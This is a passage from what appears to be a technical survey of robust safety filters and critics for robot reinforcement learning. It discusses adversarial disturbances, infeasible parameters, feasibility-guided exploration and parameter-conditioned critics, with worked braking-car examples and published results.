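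A critic can also fail because of the way the filter uses it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the last-moment switch with a limit on how much safety value the robot may lose in one step. Their filter picks the action closest to the task controller's choice that satisfies

min over d of Q(x,u,d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β(V) is positive for positive V and never larger than V. If β(V) = 0.9V, for instance, the robot may give up at most 10% of its remaining value per step, so the filter begins to make small corrections well before the boundary. They prove that if V solves the Isaacs equation exactly, a permitted action always exists from every state with V ≥ 0. The smoother rule therefore doesn't shrink the set of usable states.

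A filter can't search over all disturbances at every time step, so a disturbance network supplies d. If the network has trained against only one controller, it may be weak against actions that controller never takes. Oh and colleagues therefore retrain it against controllers from many stages of several training runs, and give it the proposed action as an input.

A simulated Go2 robot subjected to adversarial pushes of up to 50 N stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, compared with 38% of trials with a conventional switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter often switched back and forth between controllers and kept the robot from making progress.

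The new filter uses the same disturbance network that pushed the robot in these trials, so it could predict the pushes it faced. The robustness theorem covers only disturbance networks whose weights are close to those of the trained one. The paper's pendulum test is stricter because Oh and colleagues used a grid to compute the most harmful disturbance for each finished filter. All 20 pendulum runs that started near the edge of the learned safe set stayed safe.

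### Hidden mass and friction

Most of these experiments use pushes as the disturbance. Seo and Bajcsy also tested hidden physical parameters that stay fixed throughout a run. A simulated robot arm tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The simulator randomizes the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness. Because the robot doesn't receive these values, the critic that takes the mean over the world model's predictions is an averaged critic.

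They replayed 100 human demonstrations that had originally succeeded, each under 20 physical settings, with different filters correcting the motions.

| Filter | Runs that failed | Runs that completed the task | Demonstrations with no failure in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 33% | 10% |
| Mean | 40% | 31% | 11% |
| Worst of ten samples | 31% | 35% | 7% |
| Learned adversary, plausible outcomes only | 11% | 34% | 77% |
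| Learned adversary without the plausibility check | 6% | 5% | 90% |

The last column comes closest to measuring safety for every plausible model, though it covers only a sample of 20 settings. The averaged filter hardly improved on having no filter. Taking the worst of ten samples reduced the overall failure rate but protected fewer demonstrations across all settings, so here the samples seem to have missed the outcomes that mattered.

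The learned adversary avoided most failures without completing fewer tasks, but the robot ran out of time in 55% of runs, compared with 29% for the averaged filter. Many of the prevented failures seem to have become timeouts. When the adversary had no plausibility check, it trained the critic on impossible accidents, and timeouts rose to 89% of runs.

Seo and Bajcsy tested the robust filter on a real robot arm that serves a fried egg from a spatula, and changed the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. The filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

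In Queeney and Benosman's tests, adversarial training had a much smaller advantage over domain randomization. Their policies had no safety filter, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### When the adversary is weak

The critic's target uses the value under the disturbance that the adversary found, so it is too high if a worse disturbance exists. A poor adversary therefore makes the critic optimistic, while a poor controller makes it underestimate what a better controller could achieve. Training curves don't show which has happened, because a high value could come from a strong controller or from an adversary that has stopped improving.

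Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a controller from ordinary adversarial training in a simulated pendulum-balancing contest. It won 80% of its games against the disturbance it had trained with, but only 61% against the disturbance from MAGICS. Testing it only against the training disturbance would have underestimated its failure rate against MAGICS by about half.

Li and colleagues report that their controller committed no violations in two control tasks when their learned adversary applied the disturbances, while two methods trained without disturbances violated the limits substantially. The same caution applies, since their controller had trained against that adversary.

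An adversary that has converged locally may still be weak. Suppose a push from the left reduces a robot's margin to 10 cm, and a push from the right would knock it over. If pushes from every direction in between do less harm than either, any small change weakens an adversary that has learned to push from the left, so it keeps pushing from the left. Seo and Bajcsy list this among the limitations of their method, noting that its optimization may not reach a global solution.

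A better test is to freeze the finished controller and train several new adversaries against it from different starting points. If one of them causes a failure, the controller is unsafe for the declared set. If none does, the evidence for safety is stronger, but a worse disturbance may still exist.

Even a perfect adversary covers only the declared set. Li and colleagues suggest representing an error in friction as an extra force at the points of contact, and many methods similarly use forces to represent parameter changes. How large the forces must be depends on the motion. An extra 3 kg on a robot's torso acts like a downward force of 3 × (9.81 + a) newtons, where a is the upward acceleration. A limit of 50 N covers this up to about 6.9 m/s², which a hard landing can exceed. A control delay is even harder to imitate with a push to the torso.

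The limit on the force is also a design choice. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a filter for a Go2 that jumps across a 25 cm gap, with an adversary that can push with at most 30 N. The adversary is partly meant to prepare the robot for differences between the simulator and reality, but no theorem connects 30 N with the size of those differences. The MAGICS robot withstood more than twice its training force, so a controller can work outside its declared set, but this is not guaranteed.

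### The cost of caution

A worst-case critic makes the car brake for ice even on dry roads. If Θ includes values under which no controller can stay safe, the minimum over Θ is negative whatever the robot does, so it gives the robot no guidance.

Zhang and colleagues bound how much performance can be lost to pessimism. Suppose a designer has an estimate of each policy's performance that never exceeds the true value, and chooses the policy with the highest estimate. The chosen policy performs at least as well as its estimate, which is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy. If the best policy would score 100 and its estimate is 70, the chosen one scores at least 70. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true performance and its estimate, and raising that estimate without exceeding the true value tightens the bound.

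The same reasoning helps when several simulators are available. If each gives a valid lower bound, the highest of these bounds is also valid. A simulator that resembles reality poorly can lower an average over the simulators, but it can't lower the highest bound.

In their first experiment, a battery-powered robot can search for empty cans or wait for someone to bring one. A search succeeds 85–90% of the time in the seven training environments but 10% of the time in the target environment, and a failed search drains the battery. Policies from the non-robust methods keep searching and do badly, while the pessimistic ones wait. The designers had allowed the success probability to differ by up to 0.8 from its training value, just enough to reach 10% from 90%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that domain randomization can do better when the assumed differences are inaccurate.

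Robust training need not reduce performance much in ordinary conditions. When Li and colleagues switched off the disturbances, their controllers earned about as much reward as controllers trained without them.

The usual response to the objection that worst-case training is too cautious is to make Θ smaller. If the designer can rule out friction below 0.5, the car can start braking 40.8 m from the obstacle instead of 101.9 m. But if the road is icy after all, the car hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

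Seo and Bajcsy measured this trade-off on their simulated car by varying how far the adversary's chosen outcomes could depart from the model's predictions. At the limit they had calibrated on held-out data, the critic scored 6.6% of unsafe states as safe and 2.3% of safe states as unsafe. Halving the limit raised the share of unsafe states scored as safe to 27.1%. Doubling it raised the share of safe states scored as unsafe to 73.3%, which would make the filter almost useless.

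Seo and Bajcsy choose the limit so that the set has a 99% probability of containing everything that happens in a new run, provided that the run resembles the held-out data. They point out that the adversary weakens this assurance because it steers the world model towards situations that are rare in those data.

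## Parameters under which no policy is safe

Worst-case training needs a policy that can keep the robot safe under every θ in the plausible set. If the set contains even one θ under which no policy is safe, training can fail.

The car is 40 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, with friction anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0. It can stop only if friction is above about 0.51, so on slipperier roads it crashes whatever the driver does. If each run scores −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a driver who brakes at once and one who never brakes both have a worst-case score of −1. Worst-case training therefore rates them equally, even though the first stops whenever stopping is possible and the second always crashes.

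An adversary worsens the problem because it gets its full reward by choosing ice in every episode. The car then never trains on the roads where braking would have worked. If runs are scored by their signed margin, braking on ice scores better than not braking because it reduces the overshoot. But all the training data still come from ice, and if the simulator ends each episode on contact, the two score the same again.

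A parameter value is *feasible* if, from the given start, some policy keeps the robot safe under that value. Different values may need different policies. In the hidden-ice example, both positions of the ice are feasible, but no single swerve is safe for both. Dropping the infeasible values from Θ is therefore necessary for V_fix ≥ 0 but not sufficient.

### Regret as the adversary's reward

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using mazes. An adversary that only minimizes the robot's reward walls off the goal. The remedy is to train a second policy, the antagonist, in the same mazes and reward the adversary with the *regret*, which is the antagonist's return minus the main policy's return. If both policies crash on ice, the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing ice.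 If the antagonist can stop at a friction of 0.6 and the main policy can't, the regret is 1.

For tasks with a clear gap between success and failure, they prove that minimizing the worst-case regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that one policy can do this for every θ, which is false for the hidden ice. Some regret always remains in that case, and the adversary can keep returning to it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning then stagnates, because the adversary samples only environments where the regret can't fall further, even if the policy could still improve in others. The paper proposes a refined objective under which training continues on those others.

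Regret also depends on how good the antagonist is. Early in training, both policies may crash under a θ that is hard but feasible. The regret is then zero, just as it is for an impossible θ, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing the cases that the policies most need to practice.

### FARR

In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) keep the worst-case objective but penalize the adversary for choosing infeasible values of θ. Their method, FARR, counts θ as feasible if a policy trained for that θ alone can reach a chosen minimum return. The adversary receives a large penalty C for choosing any other θ. If C exceeds every return the main policy could achieve, an infeasible θ is always a worse choice for the adversary than a feasible one. They prove that an equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium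 of the game without the infeasible values, so nobody has to list those values beforehand.

In the simplest example, a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. It can't see where the bowl is, and a failed attempt reduces its reward. In ordinary worst-case training, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, and the robot learns not to try. With the penalty, the adversary chooses the harder of the two open cabinets, and the robot learns to fetch the bowl every time.

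In a second test, the robot searches a small grid for a hidden goal, surrounded by lava. Each step without reaching the goal costs 1, for up to 20 steps, and stepping into lava ends the episode at a cost of 15. The adversary in ordinary worst-case training always put the goal in the lava. A failed search costs 20, which is more than stepping into the lava, so the policy learned to do that immediately. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour because most of the random goals were in lava. Regret training used mostly reachable goals, but not the hardest mix of them. FARR had the best worst-case result on the reachable goals.

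Lanier and colleagues also pushed three simulated walking and running robots with random horizontal forces. The ordinary adversary chose forces so violent that learning failed. FARR did well at all three minimum returns they tried on each robot, while domain randomization and the regret-based method did well only at some.

FARR needs a separate training run for every θ it considers. Each experiment on the walking and running robots took about three days. The adversary finds its candidates by random search, which Lanier and colleagues list as a limitation. A failed training run also doesn't prove that θ is impossible. Some hard values of θ can be learned only after practice on easier ones, and FARR would exclude these along with the impossible ones. A minimum average return doesn't guarantee safety unless the designer sets it so high that no failing policy can reach it.

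### The largest set a policy can handle

So, Yu and colleagues address feasibility directly for safety problems in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), aims to solve

maximize the size of Θ′ ⊆ Θ, subject to: some policy never fails under any θ in Θ′

The problem always has a solution, even if Θ contains values under which no policy is safe. FGE has to find the feasible set and the policy together, since neither is known in advance.

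The parameters may include the starting state. For example, when one car follows another, θ can consist of the following car's maximum deceleration and its initial speed relative to the car ahead. For the car 40 m from a fixed obstacle, a pair of friction μ and speed v is feasible if v² ≤ 2 × 9.81 × μ × 40. The highest feasible speed is therefore 26.6 m/s on a dry road with μ = 0.9 and 12.5 m/s on ice with μ = 0.2.

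So and colleagues let the policy depend on θ, so what it does under one value doesn't restrict what it does under another. The largest Θ′ is then the set of all feasible values. Without θ, the same policy has to cover every value. In the hidden ice example, it can be safe for ice on the left or for ice on the right, but not both, so two equally large sets qualify as the largest Θ′.

### What a safe run proves

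If the simulator is deterministic, a single safe run proves that θ is feasible, because the same actions would produce the same safe run again. A crash does not prove that θ is infeasible, because a better policy might have survived.

A safe run proves that θ is feasible only for the length of that run. In most of the tests, episodes stopped after 1,000 steps, so a robot that would fall at step 1,001 still counts as safe. Randomness weakens the proof further. Suppose sensor noise makes a robot fall in half of its runs under a certain θ. The chance of at least one safe run in ten is 99.9%, so θ would almost certainly end up on the list of feasible values. For this reason, So and colleagues restrict FGE to deterministic dynamics, and they acknowledge that domain randomization handles noise more easily.

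FGE stores every θ under which any policy has had a safe run during training. It also trains a classifier to predict feasibility from θ. Recent runs alone would be misleading training data, because a weak policy crashes under many feasible values. The program therefore mixes in stored values, always labelled safe. With unlimited data and an exact fit, the classifier's output is

q(θ) = [α d(θ) + (1−α) s(θ) r(θ)] / [α d(θ) + (1−α) r(θ)]

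Here α is the share of training examples from the store, d(θ) and r(θ) measure how densely the store and the recent runs cover θ, and s(θ) is the current policy's success rate at θ. For α, So and colleagues use 0.5, and they treat θ as feasible if q is at least 0.5.

Suppose the store and the recent runs cover a solved θ equally densely, but the current policy now succeeds there only 20% of the time. Then q = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and the classifier still labels θ feasible. If the recent runs are three times as dense, q falls to 0.4 and the classifier wrongly labels θ infeasible. This error does little harm because it only leads to more training at θ.

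For an infeasible θ, both d and s are zero, so with the exact formula q is zero and the classifier never labels θ feasible. A real network smooths its output between neighbouring values of θ, so it can still misclassify θ near the feasibility boundary.

### Rehearsal and exploration

FGE uses the classifier to choose the parameters for its training episodes. After each policy update, it searches the values classified as feasible for the one under which the current policy seems most likely to fail. It adds this value to a *rehearsal buffer* and draws the parameters for some later episodes from the whole buffer.

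Training on the whole buffer prevents the circling that can occur when a policy trains only against its latest opponent. So and colleagues show this in a game where one player picks a number π between −1 and 1 to maximize πθ, and the other picks θ from the same range to minimize it. If both players make small improvements simultaneously, their choices never settle, while FGE's rule reaches the solution at zero. The general convergence proof requires a convex-concave objective and the exact worst θ in every round. Neural-network policies meet neither condition, so the proof explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

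Rehearsal can't find new feasible values of θ, because it covers only those that FGE already classifies as feasible. Most episodes therefore go to exploration, which draws θ from the original distribution and keeps it only if the classifier doesn't yet label it feasible. In the experiments, 88% of episodes came from exploration, 10% from rehearsal and 2% directly from the original distribution.

Impossible values never leave the exploration pool, which limits how much exploration helps. In one test task, 90% of starts are easy, 9.99% are impossible and 0.01% are hard but feasible. Once the policy has mastered the easy starts, one in a thousand exploration draws is hard. Hard starts then make up only about 0.09% of all episodes, nine times their original share. After the first safe run from a hard start, rehearsal can repeat that start much more often.

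This way of sampling doesn't fix an averaged critic. Suppose friction is originally uniform between 0.2 and 1.0, and FGE has learned to stop from 20 m/s on every road where 40 m is enough. Almost all exploration episodes then take place on roads where the car can't stop. A critic trained on these episodes without friction as an input would estimate the value at about −22 m, compared with −1 m under the original distribution. It would give the same estimate on every road, although the car can stop on 61% of them.

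### The benchmark

So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other ways of choosing θ: domain randomization, a version of RARL that picks θ once per episode, two curriculum methods, and four environment-design methods, including FARR and the regret method of Dennis and colleagues. All used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and reward, so differences in their results come mainly from how θ was chosen.

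The five main tasks were the toy task with 0.01% hard starts, a car on a circular track, a one-legged hopper, a running robot on a moving platform and an aircraft in formation flight. On the track, θ sets the speeds of two other cars. For the hopper, it sets the starting position above two platforms separated by a gap, and for the running robot, it sets the force that moves the platform. Because θ mostly describes starting conditions and surroundings rather than the robots' own friction or mass, the results are stronger evidence about finding rare hard cases than about coping with unknown physics.

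So and colleagues scored hard and easy parameter values separately. Hard values are those that domain randomization failed to solve with any of its random seeds but at least one other method solved. The *coverage gain* is the share of these that a method solves. Easy values are those that domain randomization solved with at least one seed, and the *coverage loss* is the share of these that a method fails to solve.

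FGE had the highest coverage gain on every task. According to So and colleagues, its coverage of the hard cases was over 50% higher than that of the best existing method. On the harder tasks, the other methods fell short of FGE by 40% to 90%. RARL had the second-highest gain on three of the five main tasks, but its training was unstable, and it consistently lost the most coverage on parameter values that domain randomization could handle.

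FGE's overall safety rate was close to 100% on all five tasks, but this rate counts only the values of θ that at least one method solved. Outside the toy task, almost all the values that only one method solved were solved by FGE, so it could score near 100% and still fail on many feasible values. Suppose 100 hard values are feasible, FGE solves 40 of them, and the other methods solve 20 of those 40. FGE would then score 100% and the others at most 50%, and the 60 feasible values that no method solved would not be counted. The comparison between methods is still informative, since FGE solved many cases that the others couldn't.

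FGE's gains on the track and the hopper came from training more on hard cases. In the rarest hard case on the track, the car must overtake through a tight gap. FGE ran far more episodes of this case than the curriculum method VDS, whose car crashed. The hopper quickly learned to stay up on flat ground, and FGE then moved a third of its episodes to the gap between the platforms until the hopper could recover there too.

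In further tests, So and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. On the track, removing exploration greatly reduced coverage. Removing rehearsal reduced coverage of hard cases less than removing exploration did, but reduced coverage of easy cases more. It also made training on the toy task unstable. Replacing the classifier with a model of the density of solved values also reduced coverage. Domain randomization improved slightly with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but still did worse than the better existing methods.

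The advantage also held on two lunar-lander tasks in which the policy receives camera images. In the harder one, the nine components of θ set the positions of the lander, the platform and the obstacles, and the platform's width. The comparison there covered only domain randomization and the two curriculum methods.

### Slow learning on rare hard parameters

Random sampling can fail on hard parameters because of averaging, but also because it can leave the policy with too little useful practice on them. To isolate this second effect, So and colleagues use a set of chains. In each chain, the policy has to choose "right" at every state to reach the end, and a single "left" ends the episode with a score of −1. The parameter θ selects the chain, and each chain has its own policy.

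A random policy gets through a chain of two binary choices a quarter of the time, and a chain of ten once in 1,024 attempts on average. The algorithm uses sampled runs to estimate how to change the policy. This estimate gets noisier as the chain gets longer, so the algorithm has to take smaller steps to remain stable. Uniform sampling gives every chain the same number of runs, so the policy learns the longest chain most slowly.

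Suppose the variance of a single estimate is 1 for a short chain and 9 for a long one, and the algorithm has 200 runs. With 100 runs each, the variances of the averages are 0.01 and 0.09. With 20 runs for the short chain and 180 for the long one, both are 0.05.

Nothing is averaged over θ here, because the chains share neither states nor policies. A critic or policy that receives θ as an input can therefore have the same problem. For example, an input indicating that the road is icy doesn't help much if training included only a few icy roads.

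This problem is worse when hard cases are rare. If they make up 0.01% of episodes, about 90% of batches of 1,024 episodes contain none. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes the same point about driving, where near misses and crashes are rare but carry most of the information about safety. Ordinary sampling then gives high-variance estimates, which can mislead training.

A related difficulty for safety critics is that failures become rarer in the data as the policy improves. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error bound for a learned feasibility function grows as violations become a smaller share of the data. Sampling hard parameters more often also helps with this, but it changes the mean that an averaged critic learns.

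### What to do with the excluded parameters

A designer who uses FGE is left with some values of θ under which no run was safe. For some of these values no safe policy exists, and for others one exists but is too hard for the training to find. The difference matters little for deployment at first, because the available policy is unsafe under both kinds of values.

A parameter value is stored as solved if any policy had a safe run under it during training, but later updates may have undone that success. The designer therefore has to test the final policy again and exclude the values under which it fails from the safe operating conditions.

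Excluding these values from Θ improves the training results but doesn't keep the robot out of the conditions they represent. The simplest precaution is not to operate the robot in those conditions. For example, a delivery robot could stay indoors when the pavement may be icy. This requires recognizing the condition before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from. If no sensor can detect it in time, the robot has to stay out of every situation in which the condition is plausible.

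Changing the starting conditions can make an infeasible θ feasible. The car can't stop on ice within 40 m from 20 m/s, but it can from 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). With that speed limit, every friction value from 0.2 to 1.0 is feasible at 40 m, and worst-case training works again. A longer sensor range would also help, because at 20 m/s on ice the car must start braking 101.9 m away.

Better hardware may be worth the cost if the lower speed is too restrictive. Tyres that raise the lowest plausible friction from 0.2 to 0.3 would allow 15.3 m/s (55 km/h) at the same distance. To let the hopper perform manoeuvres such as backflips, So and colleagues strengthened three of its four joints, one of them tenfold. Such a change alters the set of feasible values, so the designer has to repeat the training and the tests.

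If the robot might still meet an impossible θ, the designer can train it to limit the damage. Immediate braking reduces the car's impact speed on ice from 20 to 15.6 m/s. FGE's score doesn't reward the slower impact because it counts every crash the same, so the designer needs a separate objective, such as minimizing impact speed.

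## Giving the critic the parameters as an input

If the critic outputs the same number for ice and dry roads, the car has to brake 101.9 m from every obstacle, which is safe on ice but needlessly slow on dry roads. A parameter-conditioned critic receives the parameters θ along with the state. At 40 m and 20 m/s, it can output +17.3 m for the dry road and −61.9 m for ice.

### A state that includes θ

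The method treats θ as part of the state. The enlarged state is (x,θ), with the dynamics

x' = f(x,u,θ), θ' = θ

The second equation keeps friction and mass constant during an episode. The margin is still g(x), so the discounted safety equation becomes

V(x,θ) = (1−γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u,θ), θ) }

The same θ appears on both sides of the equation, so the value on ice never depends on the value on a dry road. In effect, each θ has its own equation, which is the deterministic equation of Fisac and colleagues for a single simulator. Its right-hand side therefore defines a contraction with factor γ, and the equation has exactly one solution.

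The training program needs only small changes. It must store θ with each transition, pass it to the network, and use the stored θ to compute V(x',θ) for the target. This requires no extra simulation, because the simulator has already drawn θ.

Apart from the effects of sensor noise and random pushes, records with the same x, u and θ now have the same next state and the same target. In the earlier example with targets of +4 and −2, the network no longer averages them to 1, because the two targets belong to different inputs. Bootstrapping also keeps θ fixed, so the robot sliding towards a ledge gets a value of −1 on slippery ground and +1 on ground with good grip. The critic still averages over the noise and the pushes, which vary even when θ is the same.

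How often each θ occurs in the data no longer affects the value the critic should learn, only how accurately the critic learns it. Engineers can therefore train more often on hard parameters, as FGE does, without distorting that value.

However, V(x,θ) assumes a controller that knows θ, so its minimum over the plausible set is V_know, which is higher than V_fix in the hidden-ice example. This gap disappears if the critic evaluates one fixed policy that doesn't use θ. The value is then J(π,θ), and if it is positive for every plausible θ, the policy is safe for all of them.

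### Updating the safe set during operation

Before parameter-conditioned methods, a change in mass required solving the safety equation again. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) sped this up by starting from the previous solution. When a simulated quadcopter's mass rose by 5% and the wind strengthened, the update took 2.8 hours instead of 3.7, still far too slow to use in flight.

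*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) does the computation beforehand for a range of parameters. It treats the parameters as "virtual states" that never change and trains one network on the enlarged problem. Its solver comes from *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020). The solver trains the network to satisfy a continuous-time version of the safety equation at randomly chosen points, so it requires formulas for the dynamics instead of simulator records. The amount of computation it needs depends on how complicated the solution is, not directly on the number of state variables.

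Borquez and colleagues applied the method to four simulated systems:

| System | State variables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle chasing another | 3 | Maximum turning rate of the fleeing vehicle |
| Rocket landing | 6 | Horizontal position of the landing pad |
| Robot near a walking person | 2 | The person's current position, and confidence that they are heading for their goal |
| Three vehicles avoiding collisions | 9 | Three minimum distances between vehicles |

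Training for the chase took 75 minutes on one graphics card, only slightly longer than training with a fixed turning rate. During operation, the vehicle passes its current turning limit to the network, which immediately returns the safety value and evasive action for that limit.

In one test, an engine failure temporarily cut the fleeing vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. When the network received the updated limit, its output immediately indicated that the vehicle was in danger. The vehicle turned away as hard as it could and narrowly escaped once the engine recovered. When the network used the original limit, the vehicle kept heading for its goal, started evading too late and was hit. In the rocket test, the controller that received the pad's position landed the rocket on the drifting pad, while the one that assumed a fixed position missed it.

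These are single simulated runs in which the controller received the exact parameter value, so they show that the method can work but not how often the network gets the sign wrong. Of the listed parameters, only the turning rate is a physical property of the controlled vehicle. Borquez and colleagues provide no formal safety guarantee and leave uncertain parameters to future work.

### BAS

*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* applies the idea to a real Unitree Go1 robot whose parameters are unknown. Its system, BAS, extends *Agile But Safe*, in which a critic determines when a recovery policy should take over from a fast running policy. The earlier critic received no physical parameters, but BAS gives both its running policy and its critic the payload's mass, the friction, and the shift of the centre of mass in three directions.

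The robot can't measure these quantities directly, so a neural network estimates them from the last 50 steps of readings from the robot's body sensors. Training has three phases:

1. The running policy and the estimator learn together. The policy receives a blend of true and estimated parameters, so that it can learn quickly from the true values and also get used to the estimator's errors.
2. The critic learns from the policy's episodes by minimizing squared error, with the estimated parameters as inputs.
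3. The estimator trains further on episodes in which the running and recovery policies take turns, because switching produces sensor histories that were missing from the first phase.

The recovery policy does not receive the estimates. It trains under strong randomization to work across all conditions.

Because the critic receives an estimate instead of the true θ, it still averages over all the true values that lead to the same estimate. Suppose a car's estimator outputs 0.5 equally often when the true friction is 0.4 and when it is 0.6. At a distance of 45 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the safety values are −6.0 m and +11.0 m, so the critic learns their average, +2.5 m. An accurate estimator narrows the range of true values the critic averages over, but does not eliminate the averaging.

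In simulation, BAS had far fewer collisions than the alternatives:

| System | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| BAS | 1.11% | 93.84% |
| Cost limit during training and explicit estimates, but no critic | 3.20% | 90.40% |
| BAS with a learned code instead of explicit estimates | 5.64% | 90.50% |
| BAS running policy alone | 10.35% | 89.00% |
| Rapid motor adaptation, with its learned code as a critic input | 12.51% | 80.12% |
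| *Agile But Safe* | 14.84% | 63.83% |

The remaining runs timed out without a collision. Rapid motor adaptation, an earlier method, compresses recent sensor readings into a code with no explicit physical meaning.

The drop from 14.84% to 1.11% can't be credited to the critic alone, because the running policy in BAS also receives the estimates. That policy alone collided less often than the whole older system. Adding the critic and the recovery policy removed about nine in ten of its collisions, but an averaged critic might have prevented many of them too. The published comparison doesn't include the BAS running policy with a critic that doesn't receive the parameters, so it can't isolate the effect of the critic's extra inputs.

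The training ranges may also have contributed. The tests used payloads from −2 to 12 kg and friction from 0.25 to 1.5. If *Agile But Safe* still used a policy trained with at most 1.5 kg added or removed, about four in five test payloads were outside its training range.

### How much depends on the estimator

The collision rate varied widely with the way the estimator was trained:

| Training method | Estimation loss | Collisions |
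|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.323 | 1.11% |
| Without the third phase | 0.570 | 3.10% |
| Policy receives only true values, no third phase | 1.955 | 3.71% |
| Estimator trained after the policy, no third phase | 1.511 | 6.21% |
| Policy receives only estimates, no third phase | 5.008 | 16.31% |

Better estimates mostly came with fewer collisions, but the third and fourth rows are exceptions, so how well the policy and estimator are adapted to each other seems to matter too. In the last row, the policy had to rely on poor estimates from the start of training, and the system did slightly worse than *Agile But Safe*, which uses no estimates.

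In a further test, random numbers from the same distributions replaced the estimates, and every run ended in a collision. The same change raised the collision rate of rapid motor adaptation only from 12.51% to 19.37%. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* interprets this as a sign that BAS is more adaptive and less conservative. The result also means that BAS has no fallback when its estimates are useless. Both the running policy and the critic depend on the estimates, so the test can't show which one caused the collisions.

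### Tests on the real robot

Each system ran eight trials on the real robot in each of four conditions. A trial counted as a success if the robot ran to a goal and back without a collision.

| Condition | BAS | *Agile But Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| No payload | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 5 kg payload | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Wet grass slope | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Very slippery floor and dry carpet | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
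| All trials | 81.25% | 34.38% |

The two systems did about equally well without a payload, and the gaps were largest with the heavy payload and the slippery floor. One would expect this if the improvement came from adapting to the physics. But the older system couldn't turn through 90 degrees with the 5 kg payload, which is a problem with its movement policy, not its critic.

The abstract reports a collision rate 2.36 times lower, but 2.36 is the ratio of the success rates. The failure rate fell from 65.6% to 18.75%, a factor of 3.5. With eight trials per condition, the individual rates are very uncertain. Even for a condition with eight successes in eight trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 31%.

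BAS was also faster, covering 2.4 m without obstacles in 1.41 seconds on average, compared with 1.74 seconds for the older system. It kept avoiding obstacles when someone removed an 8 kg payload during a run, and when it moved from a soapy floor to a dry mattress. The parameter estimates changed in the right direction both times, although their absolute values can be inaccurate, especially for friction, because the simulator is imperfect. BAS failed for several reasons, including the camera's narrow field of view and cluttered rooms, which caused errors in the network that estimates distances to obstacles.

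### Checking the critic at one parameter value

A critic that receives the correct θ can still output a value with the wrong sign because of training errors. Engineers can look for such errors by fixing θ in the simulator, drawing random states that the critic classifies as safe, and running the safety controller from each.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, turn this into a guarantee using *scenario optimization*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with one on a random sample. If any run fails, they raise the critic's threshold to the highest value it gave to a failed state and draw a new sample above that threshold. The procedure ends when a whole sample passes. It needs

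N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

states per sample. With probability at least 1−β, no more than a share ε of the accepted states are then unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained a network for a simulated car that has to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m. The procedure ended after four rounds, with a threshold of 0.37 m.

One badly misjudged state can force this method to discard a large region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among the N runs. The bound ε then has to satisfy

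Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. For three vehicles avoiding each other, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. This implies, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the accepted states are safe. Lowering the guaranteed share from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the accepted set by about 45%.

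They also derive the bound from *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to measure how far a model's predictions can be trusted, and they prove that the two approaches are equivalent here.

The guarantee covers states drawn at random from the accepted set. A robot in use may visit the unsafe 0.021% far more often than random sampling would. Such tests also assume that the simulator is correct at that θ.

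### Covering the gaps between tested values

Drawing θ at random along with the state would again let a pooled failure rate hide small unsafe regions. Engineers can instead repeat the test at each point on a grid of θ values, but this leaves the values in between untested. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* that covering a continuous range requires additional work.

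A *Lipschitz constant* can extend safety results from the grid points to the values of θ between them. It is a number L_θ such that changing θ by some amount changes the safety value by at most L_θ times that amount. If the grid spacing is h, every θ is within h/2 of a grid point. A state whose smallest margin at the nearest grid point exceeds L_θh/2 is therefore also safe at θ. The constant has to apply to the margin the controller actually achieves, because the critic's output may be wrong.

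In the braking car example, friction μ ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, and the car starts at distances of 40 to 60 m and speeds of up to 20 m/s. The stopping distance v²/(2 × 9.81μ) changes by v²/(2 × 9.81μ²) metres per unit of friction. This rate is largest at 20 m/s and μ = 0.6, where it is 56.6 m. With grid points at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the friction is never more than 0.05 from the nearest grid point, so the required margin is 56.6 × 0.05, or about 2.8 m.

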